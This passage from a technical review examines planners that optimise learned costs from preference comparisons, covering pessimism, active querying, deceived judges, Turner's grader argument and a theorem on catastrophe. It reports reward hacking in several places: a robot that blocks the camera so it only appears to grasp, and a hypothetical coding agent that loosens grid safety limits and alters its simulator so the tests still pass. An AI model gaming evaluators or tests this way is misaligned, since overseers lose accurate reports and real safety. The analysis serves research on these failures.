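Wang and Zhou tested MCP on eight simulated robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, with 500 or 1,000 comparisons. MCP had the best average rank of the six methods that learned from preferences, at 2.25 against 2.81 for APPO, another pessimistic method. But its average success rate was lower than APPO's, at 48.7% against 53.9% with 500 comparisons and 53.6% against 56.1% with 1,000. MR, a baseline that fits an ordinary reward to the comparisons, averaged 49.2% and 50.8%. On a sweeping task with 500 comparisons, MR succeeded 87% of the time and MCP 11%. They used only three random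 seeds per task, so the results don't show whether MCP is better or worse overall than simpler methods.

Removing either regularisation term stopped MCP from making much progress on a lever-pulling task. Wang and Zhou take this as evidence that the terms prevent over-optimism, but their formula suggests that they prevent excessive pessimism. With λ₁ = 0, the algorithm can judge a policy by any cost in the class, however badly that cost fits the comparisons, which makes it extremely pessimistic. The regularisation strength also needs tuning. On the two tasks for which Wang and Zhou report a range of settings, the headline results come from the best setting, which an engineer could not have picked without a measure of true success.

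### What pessimism gives up

A pessimistic planner should do about as well as the best behaviour covered by the data, provided the true cost is among those it considers, but it gives up improvements that can't be confirmed from the data. The table compares three planners for the cart, each given the same two plausible costs and a speed limit of 5.

| Planner minimises | Speed | Cost if the cubic is true | Cost if −s is true |
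|---|---|---|---|
| Best-fitting cost, −s | 5.0 | 7.5 | −5.0 |
| Average of the two | 2.6 | −0.9 | −2.6 |
| Worse of the two | 1.8 | −1.2 | −1.8 |

The pessimistic planner does best if high speeds are dangerous and worst if they are not. The better choice of planner depends on the stakes and on how likely each cost is to be correct, and the comparisons determine neither. In the second spring experiment (Section 4), a strong penalty on unfamiliar trajectories would probably have excluded the fastest controllers.

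Developers often train a language model on fixed data first, holding it close to the original model, and then continue training against a learned reward. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that a more conservative first stage can increase exploitation of the reward in the second, although developers generally expect it to make the second stage safer. This happened even though the reward in the paper's experiments came from an ensemble of three models.

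## Do new comparisons where the planner goes repair the cost?

The restraints in Sections 5 and 6 mostly rely on comparisons the engineer already has. If the judge is still available, the engineer can ask for more comparisons, chosen according to what the planner does. The engineer trains σ, plans with it, and asks the judge to compare the resulting plan with an alternative from the same starting state. The engineer then adds the answer to the training data and repeats the process.

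This loop is good at correcting errors that make bad plans look good, because the planner selects those plans and the judge then compares them. It is much less effective at correcting errors that make good plans look bad. It also requires trials that may be dangerous, and it can't correct the judge's own mistakes.

### Correcting the errors that the planner exploits

In the speed example of Section 3, the true cost is −s + 0.1s³ and the recorded speeds lie between 0 and 1. With the learned cost σ = −s, the planner runs the cart at its top speed of 5. Suppose the judge now compares each plan with a recorded run at speed 1. The engineer fits σ = −s + bs³, starting with b = 0 and raising b only as far as each answer requires.

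| Round | b | Planned speed | True cost of the plan | Judge prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5.0 | 7.5 | Speed 1 |
| 2 | 0.032 | 3.2 | 0.1 | Speed 1 |
| 3 | 0.069 | 2.2 | −1.1 | The plan |

The first two answers lower the true cost to −1.1, close to the minimum of −1.2. The third answer agrees with σ, so the planner keeps choosing 2.2 and the true cost stops falling. The repair also depends on the cubic term, because none of the straight-line costs from Section 3 fits the first answer.

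Comparisons that use the planner's plans can correct the cost far more than comparisons of random ones. In an example from Section 3, a planner exploited 10,000 meaningless weights in σ by moving every number slightly in the right direction. If the judge calls the altered option and the original equally good, the smallest change to the weights that fits this answer sets all 10,000 to zero, because the planner's change lined up with every one of them. A comparison between two options that differ at random removes on average only one ten-thousandth of the weights' total squared size. The example is unusually favourable because σ is linear and the weights are equal in size. A neural network may still have other exploitable patterns after training removes the first.

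*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* tested collecting every comparison at the start of training, with no new ones added later. On the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced extremely long volleys. The agent's behaviour changed as it learned, so the early comparisons captured only part of the true reward. The paper concludes that people need to give feedback throughout training.

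Retraining the reward during learning means that the agent's objective keeps changing. *B-Pref* (2021) notes that the 2017 experiments used on-policy algorithms, which learn only from the agent's current behaviour, to reduce this problem. A model predictive controller hardly has the problem, because it replans at every time step with the current σ.

Language model developers can work in rounds, each time collecting comparisons of the trained model's answers, fitting a new reward model and training the language model again. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated this process with a fixed reward model in place of people. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds and it never disappeared. Restarting each round from the original language model was the most robust choice, although it left less room for optimisation.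 Restarting was probably more robust because a model carried over from the previous round keeps behaviour it learned by exploiting the old reward.

### Good plans that the judge never sees

Suppose a planner can choose among three plans.

| Plan | Learned cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 1 |

Suppose the planner picks plan A, the judge prefers plan B, and training raises the cost of A. The planner then picks B, the judge again prefers it to A, and nothing further changes. Plan C is the best, but its learned cost is too high, so the planner never shows it to the judge. More rounds won't help unless training on comparisons of other plans happens to lower C's cost.

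Bemporad and Piga warn of this in controller tuning, where a person compares settings of a controller and an algorithm proposes the next setting to try. An algorithm that always proposes the minimum of the surrogate "may easily miss the global minimum", they write. Their own algorithm, GLISp, therefore subtracts a bonus for unexplored settings, as Section 2 described. In the notation of Previtali, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2022), in *GLISp-R*, the bonus for a setting x is proportional to

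z(x) = (2/π) · arctan(1 / Σ 1/‖x − x_i‖²)

where the sum runs over the settings x_i tried so far. It is zero at every tried setting and approaches 1 far away from all of them.

Bemporad and Piga's second rule proposes the setting with the highest estimated probability of beating the best one so far. If all preferences have equal weight, this probability depends only on the surrogate's value at that setting and rises as the value falls, so the rule picks the same setting as minimising the surrogate and adds no exploration. It still did about as well as the first rule on their test problems, perhaps because about a third of the trials were spread over the whole space before either rule was used.

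Previtali and colleagues found that GLISp's bonus, z(x), shrinks as more settings are tried, even if none of them is closer to x. With one tried setting at distance 1 from x, z(x) is 0.5. With ten at that distance it is 0.06, and with 100 it is 0.006. The surrogate's term does not shrink in the same way, so GLISp gradually turns into plain minimisation of the surrogate. On two test problems, it found a near-optimal setting in only 70% and 31% of 100 runs.

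Their replacement, GLISp-r, solved both problems. It rescales the surrogate and the bonus to similar ranges and gives the surrogate a weight of 0.95, 0.7, 0.35 or 0, moving to the next weight whenever a trial fails to beat the best setting so far. The zero weight, at which the algorithm ignores the surrogate and tries the setting with the largest bonus, is included for a proof of convergence. If the trials eventually come arbitrarily close to every possible setting, the best setting tried must approach the true optimum, provided the person's preferences are consistent and don't jump between nearly identical settings.

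The proof has a gap, however, because it assumes that every exploratory trial is at least some fixed distance from all earlier ones, which is impossible for an endless series of trials in a bounded region. With four or more parameters, the conclusion can also fail. A sum of inverse squared distances then has no minimum inside the region, for the same reason that the electric potential of positive point charges has none in empty space. The largest bonus therefore always lies on the boundary, so the exploratory trials test only extreme settings. This may be why a version that always used a weight of 0 solved none of the five-parameter problems. A theorem that Previtali and colleagues cite shows that choosing the setting farthest from its nearest tried neighbour would close the gap.

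Even a sound proof of this kind guarantees little in practice. Previtali and colleagues point out that theirs gives no rate of convergence and would also hold for a method that ignored the preferences. A plan in the spring experiments contains 20 numbers, so trying every combination of ten values for each would take 10²⁰ trials.

Asking a person for good options may take less effort. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) combined comparisons of trajectories with expert demonstrations. In seven of nine games, the resulting agents beat a baseline that only imitated the experts. A demonstration can show the judge and the classifier a plan like C that the planner would never have proposed. Demonstrations don't prevent exploitation, though, and the paper reports cases of reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high learned reward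 without doing what people wanted.

### Forty comparisons instead of 300

GLISp searches for one good setting, and Bemporad and Piga caution against using its surrogate to predict preferences far from the settings already tried. Planning places greater demands on a learned cost, because the controller minimises it from a different state at every time step. El Hasnaouy and colleagues tested two ways of choosing comparisons for such a cost.

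The experiment reused the springs and the settling-time formula from Section 4, including its tie-break on peak force, and limited the forces to 2. For the initial data, two of ten controllers with random weights each produced a trajectory from each of 20 random starting states, and the formula was used to label each pair. Each strategy then added 20 more comparisons, one at a time, and σ was retrained after each answer.

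The first strategy chooses from a pool of 280 unlabelled pairs that the same ten controllers produced. It picks the pair with the highest value of U × D, where

U = 0.5 − |P − 0.5|

and P is the classifier's probability that the first trajectory is preferred. D is the pair's distance from the nearest labelled pair plus the distance between its own two trajectories. A pair with P = 0.6 has a U of 0.4 and a pair with P = 0.95 has a U of 0.05, so the second needs a D more than eight times as large to come first.

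The second strategy, query synthesis, produces new trajectories. It picks a starting state far from those already used and runs both the current learned controller and another controller from it, the other chosen at random from the original ten and those learned in earlier rounds. The judge then decides which trajectory is better. Only this strategy shows the judge what minimising σ leads to. The first strategy selects better comparisons, but from a pool that contains only the original controllers' behaviour.

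El Hasnaouy and colleagues used 200 new starting states to compare the results with those of a controller trained on all 300 pairs (the first 20 plus the whole pool).

| Controller | Labelled pairs | Average settling time | Longest settling time | Preferred to the 300-pair controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 300 | 8.86 | 17 | n/a |
| Pool strategy | 40 | 8.48 | 13 | 101 of 200 |
| Query synthesis | 40 | 9.55 | 19 | 98 of 200 |

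Both strategies matched the larger dataset with less than a seventh of the labels, and both did better than 20 pairs chosen at random from the pool. The controller from query synthesis was slower on average but gentler. Of its 98 wins, 61 came from the tie-break, and when the two controllers settled equally fast, its peak force averaged about 40% lower.

In the 2025 study, the learned controllers needed hundreds of comparisons to outperform the controllers that generated the data. Part of the improvement since then may come from pairing only trajectories that start from the same state. This rule excludes the easy pairs described in Section 4, which would add little to what σ learns about good control. The comparison with 300 pairs is fairer because all pairs in the new study follow the rule.

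The count of 40 leaves out some of the judging. After each answer, El Hasnaouy and colleagues fitted σ twice, once from a random starting point and once from the previous parameters. They kept the version whose controller had the shorter worst-case settling time over ten fixed starting states. As they acknowledge, an engineer without a formula would have to ask the operator to compare the two controllers. Asking for one comparison per round would double the number of questions after the first 20 pairs, and asking for one from each of the ten states would add 200 questions.

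The paper also notes that query synthesis has no exploration term and can get stuck. The random opponents help a little, since they may do something better than the current controller, but they come from a small set and are not chosen for unfamiliar behaviour. The paper reports no repeated runs with different initial data, so the small difference between the strategies may be due to chance.

The experiment provides little evidence of how well the loop repairs exploitation, because there was little exploitation to repair. The quadratic form of σ already ruled out the worst errors, and the pool strategy did at least as well without showing the judge any trajectory from a planner. There is much better evidence that well-chosen questions reduce the number of labels needed.

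### Learning from failed plans

In *Traj-LeWM*, Huang, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained a neural-network cost partly on a planner's failures. They started with LeWM, a system that plans from camera images. It converts each image into a list of numbers, predicts how the numbers will change under a sequence of actions, and searches for the sequence whose predicted endpoint is closest to an image of the goal. This distance ignores the route, and a plan whose predicted endpoint is close to the goal may still fail when the robot carries it out.

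Traj-LeWM adds a learned cost for the whole predicted trajectory. It trains this cost with the same logistic loss on score differences as a preference classifier, but without human comparisons. The preferred option is always an expert's recorded trajectory. The other option is the same trajectory paired with the wrong goal, a copy with noise added between its start and end, or a failed attempt by the planner. After each pass through the data, the planner attempts 200 tasks in simulation with the current model, and each failure is paired with an expert trajectory that has the same start and goal.

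The planner that collects these failures minimises only the distance to the goal. Huang and colleagues left out the learned cost so that it would not filter out the failures it was meant to be trained on. As a result, training never includes the plans that minimising the learned cost would produce, and any errors that only a planner minimising that cost would exploit remain.

In the final system, the planner minimises the goal distance plus the learned cost. Huang and colleagues first rescale the learned cost so that its interquartile range over a set of candidate plans matches that of the goal distances. They then multiply it by a weight between 0.5 and 0.8, depending on the task. The table gives success rates in per cent on four simulated tasks: pushing a block, moving a cube, reaching with an arm and walking between rooms.

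| Training | Planner minimises | Push | Cube | Reach | Rooms | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | Goal distance | 96 | 74 | 86 | 87 | 85.8 |
| With artificial pairs | Goal distance | 96 | 79 | 80 | 94 | 87.3 |
| With artificial pairs and failures | Goal distance | 98 | 80 | 84 | 94 | 89.0 |
| With artificial pairs and failures | Learned cost | 78 | 69 | 94 | 80 | 80.3 |
| With artificial pairs and failures | Both | 99 | 88 | 93 | 94 | 93.5 |

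The full system beat LeWM by 3 to 14 points on every task. But when the planner minimised the learned cost alone, it did worse on average than the original LeWM, and on the pushing task it fell from 98% to 78%. The learned cost still ranked runs well. Among pairs of one successful and one failed run that ended about equally close to the goal, it gave the successful run the lower cost 83% to 94% of the time, depending on the task. This resembles Section 4, where rewards that ranked recorded trajectories well were poor objectives. The goal distance seems to keep the planner in a region where the learned cost is useful, although on the reaching task the learned cost did just as well alone as with the goal distance.

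These results cover only three settings of the weight: zero, the chosen value, and the learned cost alone. Huang and colleagues don't report other values or explain how they chose these, so we don't know at what weight the learned cost begins to do harm. The table also doesn't show what the failures contributed to the learned cost, because the combined score wasn't tested without them. When the planner ignored the learned cost, adding the failures raised the average from 87.3% to 89.0%, which could be chance.

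On a real robot arm, the number of successes rose from 10 to 14 out of 20 short tasks, and collisions fell from four to two. Huang and colleagues call this result preliminary, and with 20 tasks the improvement could easily be due to chance.

### Trials that are too dangerous or expensive

The loop works by letting the planner make mistakes. This is acceptable in a simulator, but on a chemical plant, a mistake as serious as the speed of 5 in the cart example might cause enough damage to prevent any further comparisons. Exploration adds to the danger because it favours unfamiliar plans. GLISp subtracts a measure of unfamiliarity from the cost, whereas the pessimistic planners of Section 6 add one. An engineer can use both, exploring in simulation and planning cautiously in operation.

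*C-GLISp* (Zhu, Piga and Bemporad, 2021) makes exploration somewhat safer by also asking the judge whether each trial was feasible and whether it was satisfactory. The algorithm estimates how likely a new setting is to be feasible and to be satisfactory by averaging the earlier answers, giving the most weight to nearby settings. It then penalises settings that are likely to fail on either count. The penalties weaken when the estimates predict the existing answers badly.

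On the hardest of three test problems, C-GLISp ended with a feasible setting in 96 of 100 runs, compared with 66 for GLISp. But C-GLISp never came within 5% of the best feasible value, while GLISp did in 28 runs. Zhu and colleagues then used C-GLISp to tune an MPC controller for a simulated car that had to stay in its lane and overtake another vehicle. One author acted as judge, and after 50 simulated drives and 49 comparisons the controller drove smoothly and safely. C-GLISp is not guaranteed to converge to the best setting.

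C-GLISp still learns which settings are infeasible by trying some of them. In the driving study, infeasible drives included collisions with the other vehicle. The algorithm chose the first ten settings at random, before the penalties had any effect. If even one such failure is unacceptable, the trials have to stay in simulation.

The judge can also compare behaviour that has not happened. ReQueST (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) learns a model of the environment from existing data and uses it to generate hypothetical trajectories for a person to label. It generates trajectories with high predicted reward to expose plans that an agent would exploit, and ones with low predicted reward so the person can point out good behaviour that the reward model scores too low, like plan C above. It also generates trajectories that are novel or that get conflicting predictions from an ensemble of reward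 models. In tests with simulated users, ReQueST corrected reward hacking before the agent acted in the real environment.

Liu, Datta and colleagues applied a learned dynamics model to preference comparisons in 2023 and reported that this took far fewer interactions with the environment than methods without one. The idea suits MPC because the controller already contains a model that can simulate any plan. However, the judge's answer is only as reliable as the simulation. If the model wrongly predicts that a gripper will clear the edge of a table, the judge will approve a plan that ends in a collision.

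### Judges who are deceived

More comparisons can correct random mistakes. If each of 25 judges independently has a 20% chance of choosing the worse plan, the majority will be wrong less than once in 1,000 times. But if all 25 watch the same misleading video, they may all make the same mistake, in which case further comparisons will only make σ reproduce it more closely.

The planner also searches for such mistakes, just as it searches for errors in σ. In a 2017 example from OpenAI, people judged videos of a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. The robot learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. Every round of the loop would reward this behaviour, because the judge does prefer the video.

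The checks from earlier sections don't detect this kind of error because they all use the judge's answers as the standard. The classifier still predicts held-out answers accurately, the planner's plans still win their comparisons against good alternatives, and the members of an ensemble still agree.

The judge needs better information about each plan. In the spring experiments, more comparisons of 15-step recordings could not have shown whether a run stayed in the target zone after the recording ended (Section 4), but a few 30-step recordings could have. For a robot that feeds a patient, a second camera or a measurement of how much food reached the mouth would reveal a spill that the first camera missed.

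## Should a capable planner minimise a learned evaluator at all?

The remedies so far improve σ or restrain the planner, but one part of the system still searches for whatever another part rates well. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that developers of very capable systems should abandon this design. His critics replied that his alternative has the same problem, but harder to see.

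### Aiming at the rating

Turner calls the planner an actor and the learned evaluator a grader. In his main example, a developer wants an AI system to make as many diamonds as possible. The developer trains a grader to estimate how many diamonds a plan would produce, and an actor to find plans with high estimates. If both parts of the training succeed, the actor looks for high estimates, and a plan that the grader overrates serves that purpose as well as one that really produces diamonds. A more capable actor finds more such plans. In Turner's terms, the developer has aligned the system to evaluations of diamond production, which is a different goal from producing diamonds.

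He illustrates this with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about working hard, or she could make him care about plans that she would rate as hard work. At first the two versions of the boy behave alike. But the mother has a crush on the gym teacher, which slightly raises her rating of any plan that puts her son near the gym. The boy who wants high ratings starts spending time there. Once he understands her well enough, he finds that she would rate drawing strange symbols on a blackboard with his head tilted at ten million, while honest work gets eight or nine. The boy who cares about work has no reason to look for such a plan.

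Turner accepts that this is a form of the optimizer's curse, but he thinks calling it Goodhart's law hides the size of the mismatch. He expects that someone who loves pink diamonds and someone who loves white ones would both make diamonds if they became immensely capable, despite their different goals, but that a system aimed at ratings of diamond plans would make none. He doesn't think a simpler goal would help, because a grader of plans for planting flowers still has to rate every plan the actor can come up with, and one badly overrated plan is enough to ruin the result. In a later essay, *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, he calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural".

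Turner's argument concerns systems that search for high ratings when they act. He does not object to using ratings as rewards during training. The argument does not depend on the actor tampering with the grader, which may be only a formula. He expects little trouble when the system has few actions to choose from, or when the designer has listed the acceptable plans in advance.

The spring controller of Krupa and colleagues is close to these safe cases because its plans are short and its cost is quadratic. For systems that plan in the open world, Turner is about 95% confident that developers will not train a grader that withstands an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter than the actor.

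### Values that guide the search

Turner's alternative is an agent whose values determine which plans it thinks of, instead of being used to score every possible plan. He defines a value as a collection of learned influences on decisions, each active in certain situations. A person who values candy might have thousands of these influences, such as one towards reaching for candy when it is in view and another towards planning to buy some when hungry. Removing a few would not stop the person from valuing candy. A grader under unlimited search is more fragile, because the actor needs to find only one error in it.

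He adds that an agent able to predict the results of its own thinking would avoid some lines of thought. If it values diamonds and predicts that a search would end in a plan that merely looks good, it has a reason not to run that search, so although it can still make mistakes, it does not look for them.

Turner sketches such a planner in code and warns that the sketch leaves a lot out. The planner starts with a plan to do nothing and uses a generative model to generate five modifications. It adopts a modification if it raises the predicted number of diamonds, and continues until the model produces no further improvement.

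This search can still push σ down a long way while considering only five options at a time, because accepted changes accumulate. In the example from Section 3, σ has 10,000 tiny meaningless weights. Suppose each proposal moves one randomly chosen number to 0.1 above or below its starting value, and the planner keeps the change if σ falls. After 20,000 proposals, about 63% of the numbers have moved in the direction that lowers σ, for a total fall of 6.3. The best of 20,000 independent random changes to all the numbers would lower σ by only about 0.4. Turner's planner would avoid this outcome if its generative model proposed only sensible changes, so its safety depends heavily on that model.

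### Why critics think the problem remains

Critics made the same point in general terms. If an agent considers only two or three plans, something must have selected them from all the plans it could have considered. The selection might favour plans that resemble past successes, which is fairly safe but excludes new ideas. It might come from the agent's values, in which case somebody has to explain how the agent got the right values. Or it might be weak, in which case the agent is probably not very capable.

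Planning is also hard to give up. A trained system may learn to plan internally even if its developer doesn't write an explicit planner, and critics know of no equally powerful substitute for planning. Even if some developers avoided hard search, others might use it, and their systems could outcompete the rest. Turner answers that he doesn't object to planning, but thinks maximising over all plans is wasteful because the system has to spend effort protecting its evaluator from its own search. This would be a good answer if his reflective planner existed, but he offers only a sketch of it.

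The most serious reply is that training can instil the wrong values just as it can produce the wrong grader. The mother might end up with a son who values difficult work for its own sake, takes ever harder courses and gets ever worse grades. If a developer rewards a system for producing something that looks like a diamond but is a picture of one, the system could come to value pictures of diamonds and use all its abilities to make them. Turner's point about removing a few influences does not help here, because the whole value is aimed at the wrong thing. The developer would still see a capable search heading for an error, even though nothing is being exploited from the agent's perspective.

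Critics also object that Turner's argument applies mainly to fixed, simple graders. A better grader could examine the reasoning behind a plan as well as the plan, give no rating to plans it cannot interpret, and improve as the actor does. It could also reject any plan that makes the actor more capable without strengthening the grader. Turner replies that an actor would search for flaws in these precautions too. In the evidence from Section 7, new comparisons reduced over-optimisation but did not end it, which partly supports both sides.

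### How accurate does the evaluation have to be?

Both sides agree that hard search against a fixed, flawed evaluator goes wrong and that a capable agent with the wrong values is dangerous. They disagree about how accurate human judgement has to be in each design.

Defenders of Turner's view argue that instilling the right values in an agent requires less of the developer than training it to pursue a grader's ratings, because the grader must also withstand anything the agent can imagine. They add that an agent with the right values has its own reasons to improve its judgement and avoid being fooled. A critic answers that both designs depend on accurate evaluation, since a developer who cannot tell a diamond from a picture of one during training will reward the wrong behaviour and instil the wrong value. The critic also points out that a developer who can always tell them apart already has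 a robust grader.

The critic acknowledges that the word "always" matters. Perhaps evaluation that is 80% of the way to perfect is enough to instil good values, while a grader under hard search needs to be more than 99% of the way there. The grader needs to be more accurate because it has to be right about everything the planner can reach, whereas a judge used only in training has to be right only about behaviour that occurs in training.

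However, training is also a search. The Reacher policy from Section 4 spun the arm because training had rewarded spinning, even though the policy did not consult a reward or compare plans when it acted. So moving a flawed evaluator from planning into training does not make it harmless. It might do less damage if training stops early or the policy rarely tries the exploit during training, which is roughly the condition Turner's proposal requires.

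Turner's description is literally true when an engineer passes σ to a solver as the entire objective. The solver returns whatever has the lowest σ, and nothing else in the system represents what the operator wanted. The exchange relied on thought experiments, so it remains an open question whether his alternative would do better in a very capable system.

### How much would the designer have to specify?

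Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) model part of this dispute mathematically in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They study an agent that knows its environment perfectly and maximises a fixed proxy objective, which the designer specified before the agent learned about the environment. The proxy is consequentialist, meaning it scores only outcomes, not the actions that led to them. An outcome might be the whole future record of what happens. The true reward of an outcome lies between −1 and 1.

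The definition of catastrophe uses two baselines. The first is the best average true reward of an uninformed policy, one that depends on neither the environment nor the designer's preferences. A robot controlled by an untrained network would probably fall over and lie there, doing little good or harm. The second is the best average true reward from maximising an uninformed objective, such as the output of an untrained reward network. A superintelligent robot with that objective would rearrange the world into some arbitrary state, which would probably be terrible for people.

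Marklund and colleagues assume that the second baseline is near zero and the first is well above it. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between the two. The threshold may be just below the uninformed policy's level, so a modest loss can meet this formal definition of catastrophe. The definition matches the ordinary meaning of the word only if the baselines are far apart and the threshold is well inside the gap between them.

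They illustrate this with a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. If the agent does nothing, or acts at random, the grid continues much as before. Its objective rewards fewer outages and good results in simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that the software still passes. Only a competent agent could do this. A designer could forbid these two changes after seeing them, but could not list every such change in advance.

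The main theorem gives a minimum amount of information that a safe objective must contain about the true reward. It is easiest to follow in a simplified version with only safe and unsafe outcomes. Suppose a fraction q of all outcomes are safe and each outcome has a probability p of being attainable, independently of whether it is safe. Imagine that the outcomes are divided at random into 1/p groups, and that only one group will turn out to be attainable. The designer doesn't know which, so the objective has to place a safe outcome at the top of nearly every group. If the agent is to reach a safe outcome with probability at least V, where V exceeds q, the required number of bits is at least

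(1/p) · [V log₂(V/q) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − q))]

The bracket is the information needed for one group, and dividing by p multiplies it by the number of groups. For V = 0.5, the formula gives:

| Share of outcomes that are safe | Bits if 1 in 1,000 is attainable | Bits if 1 in a billion is attainable |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 29 | 29 million |
| 10% | 740 | 740 million |
| 1% | 2,300 | 2.3 billion |
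| One in a million | 9,000 | 9 billion |

The general theorem replaces p with the attainability of the most attainable outcome, averaged over possible environments. It replaces q with the average true reward from the best uninformed objective, plus half that reward's standard deviation.

This also limits what a preference dataset can achieve. Each answer to a comparison contains at most one bit, so n comparisons provide at most n bits if the engineer chose the pairs without any other knowledge of the person's preferences. The largest dataset in the experiments of Aouad and colleagues had 300,000 comparisons. With 1% of outcomes safe, that could be enough only if at least one outcome in about 129,000 is attainable. This count leaves out pretraining, which gives a reward model built from a language model information about what people like before it sees any comparisons. A model with seven billion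 16-bit parameters can store up to 112 billion bits, though nobody knows how many of them concern preferences.

Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be far larger. They suggest that describing one outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that a safe objective might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But the bound counts only the bits needed to find some safe outcome, which can be far fewer than the bits needed to describe one fully. If 1% of outcomes are safe, finding one takes about seven bits, and if one in a million is safe, it takes about 20. It would take terabytes only if safe outcomes were almost unimaginably rare.

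### Testing the assumptions

Relaxing the assumption that most outcomes are nearly worthless lowers the requirement but still leaves it large. In the table, raising the share of safe outcomes from 1% to 40% reduces the requirement by a factor of about 80, but if one outcome in a billion is attainable, it is still 29 million bits. The assumption matters more for whether there is a catastrophe to avoid. If an arbitrary objective usually led to results as good as those of an untrained policy, there would be no gap between the baselines. This seems unlikely for a superintelligent robot, but in a narrow task a little prior knowledge can make even random costs usable, as the known target did in the spring experiments.

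A stronger assumption is that the true reward of one outcome gives no information about the reward of another, whereas preference classifiers depend on such information. Marklund and colleagues address this with a second theorem, in which outcomes fall into known categories. Outcomes in the same category have the same reward, and rewards are independent across categories. They argue that the requirement may be just as large, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable together.

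That argument depends on how strongly outcomes in the same category tend to be attainable together. Suppose each category contains 1,000 outcomes, and each outcome is attainable with probability 1 in 1,000. If the outcomes in a category are either all attainable or all unattainable, the category is also attainable with probability 1 in 1,000, and the requirement stays at the 2,300 bits in the table. If the outcomes are attainable independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one in the category is attainable, and the requirement drops to about four bits. Broad categories such as "the grid keeps running normally" are probably attainable in most environments. The designer would still need an objective that correctly distinguishes outcomes in the category from those outside it, including any that a capable agent has constructed to resemble it.

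The theorem also has little bearing on many of the planners in earlier sections. A language model can produce any text, so if the outcome is the text of its answer, every outcome is attainable. The factor 1/p is then 1, and the minimum is a few bits. The same applies to a controller whose engineer knows in advance which trajectories are feasible. The paper's claim to cover any objective from modern industrial development is therefore too broad. The result applies mainly to agents whose objectives score distant consequences in a world that the designer cannot predict. The learned costs of the other planners can still be unsafe, since the theorem gives only a necessary condition, and such costs failed for other reasons in the earlier experiments.

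The result depends above all on the objective staying fixed. In the simplified version, the designer needs so much information because they write the objective before knowing which group of outcomes is attainable. If they could wait until the agent had worked that out, they would have to rank only that group. With 1% of outcomes safe, the minimum information needed would fall from 2.3 billion bits to 2.3 bits.

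Marklund and colleagues recognise this and suggest that the agent keep learning preferences as it acts, by receiving feedback, asking questions and observing its surroundings. They leave open when this would be enough. The agent would have to reveal its options before doing anything irreversible, and the judge would have to understand them, which is difficult for the reasons given in Section 7.

### Limited capability can be useful

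A further theorem, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law, shows that an objective that carries little information can still help if the agent does not optimise it too hard. The agent starts with a random choice among the best uninformed policies, and a KL penalty, like those in Section 5, keeps it close to that choice. For any positive amount of information, some objective and some strength of optimisation give a better average result than the uninformed policies. The proof assumes only that some of these policies sometimes turn out better than others.

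The reason is similar to Laidlaw and colleagues' argument in Section 5. Weakly optimising any objective that correlates positively with the true reward also improves the true reward.

The theorem does not establish that the gain is large, or that a designer's actual objective is among those that help. It also gives no way to find the right strength from the proxy alone, so an engineer still needs real judgements to set it.

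### Training a policy on preferences directly

Marklund and colleagues note that developers usually stop training early and then deploy a system with fixed parameters. Such a system may not explicitly maximise anything when it acts, and Marklund and colleagues leave open whether it is safe. A developer can go further and never train a separate σ, which leaves a planner no evaluator to exploit.

DPO, introduced in Section 2, works this way. It starts from exponential tilting, the exact solution of the KL-penalised problem in Section 5. If π₀(T) and π(T) are the probabilities of answer T under the original and trained models, solving for the cost gives

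σ(T) = −β log(π(T)/π₀(T)) + a constant for the prompt

The constant cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. Substituting the rest into the Bradley–Terry formula gives

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(β log(π(B)/π₀(B)) − β log(π(A)/π₀(A))))

The developer adjusts π to fit people's choices with the usual cross-entropy loss. The finished model generates an answer without searching for one with a low cost.

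The cost is still present, though, as the change in each answer's log-probability, and the comparisons leave as much of it undetermined as before. For example, if a prompt has three possible answers, and people preferred A to B but never compared C with either, the comparisons don't determine C's cost relative to the other two.

| Answer | Original model | Trained model 1 | Trained model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
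| A | 40% | 72% | 9% |
| B | 40% | 8% | 1% |
| C | 20% | 20% | 90% |

Both trained models make A nine times as likely as B, so they have the same loss. With β = 1, each predicts a 90% chance that a person prefers A. But the second model nearly always gives answer C, which may be terrible. Its KL divergence from the original model is 1.18 nats, compared with 0.29 for the first. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would sample C during training and penalise the second model for its extra divergence. The DPO loss doesn't include C, so which of the two models training produces depends only on how the network tends to generalise.

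Experiments confirm that the problem persists. In Rafailov and colleagues' 2024 study of direct alignment algorithms (fitted curves in Section 5), quality often began to fall before the first pass through the dataset was complete. The results of *Pessimism's Paradox* (Section 6) are a further warning for developers who train systems in stages.

Direct training does remove the danger that a planner given more computing time finds a worse exploit of the same σ. That protection lasts only while nobody searches over the model's outputs. If a developer draws 1,000 answers and keeps the one whose log-probability rose most during training, the implicit cost becomes a planning cost again.

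An engineer who replaces an MPC controller with a policy trained on preferences would also lose the explicit limits on states and inputs that the MPC solver enforces, unless they add a separate mechanism to enforce them.
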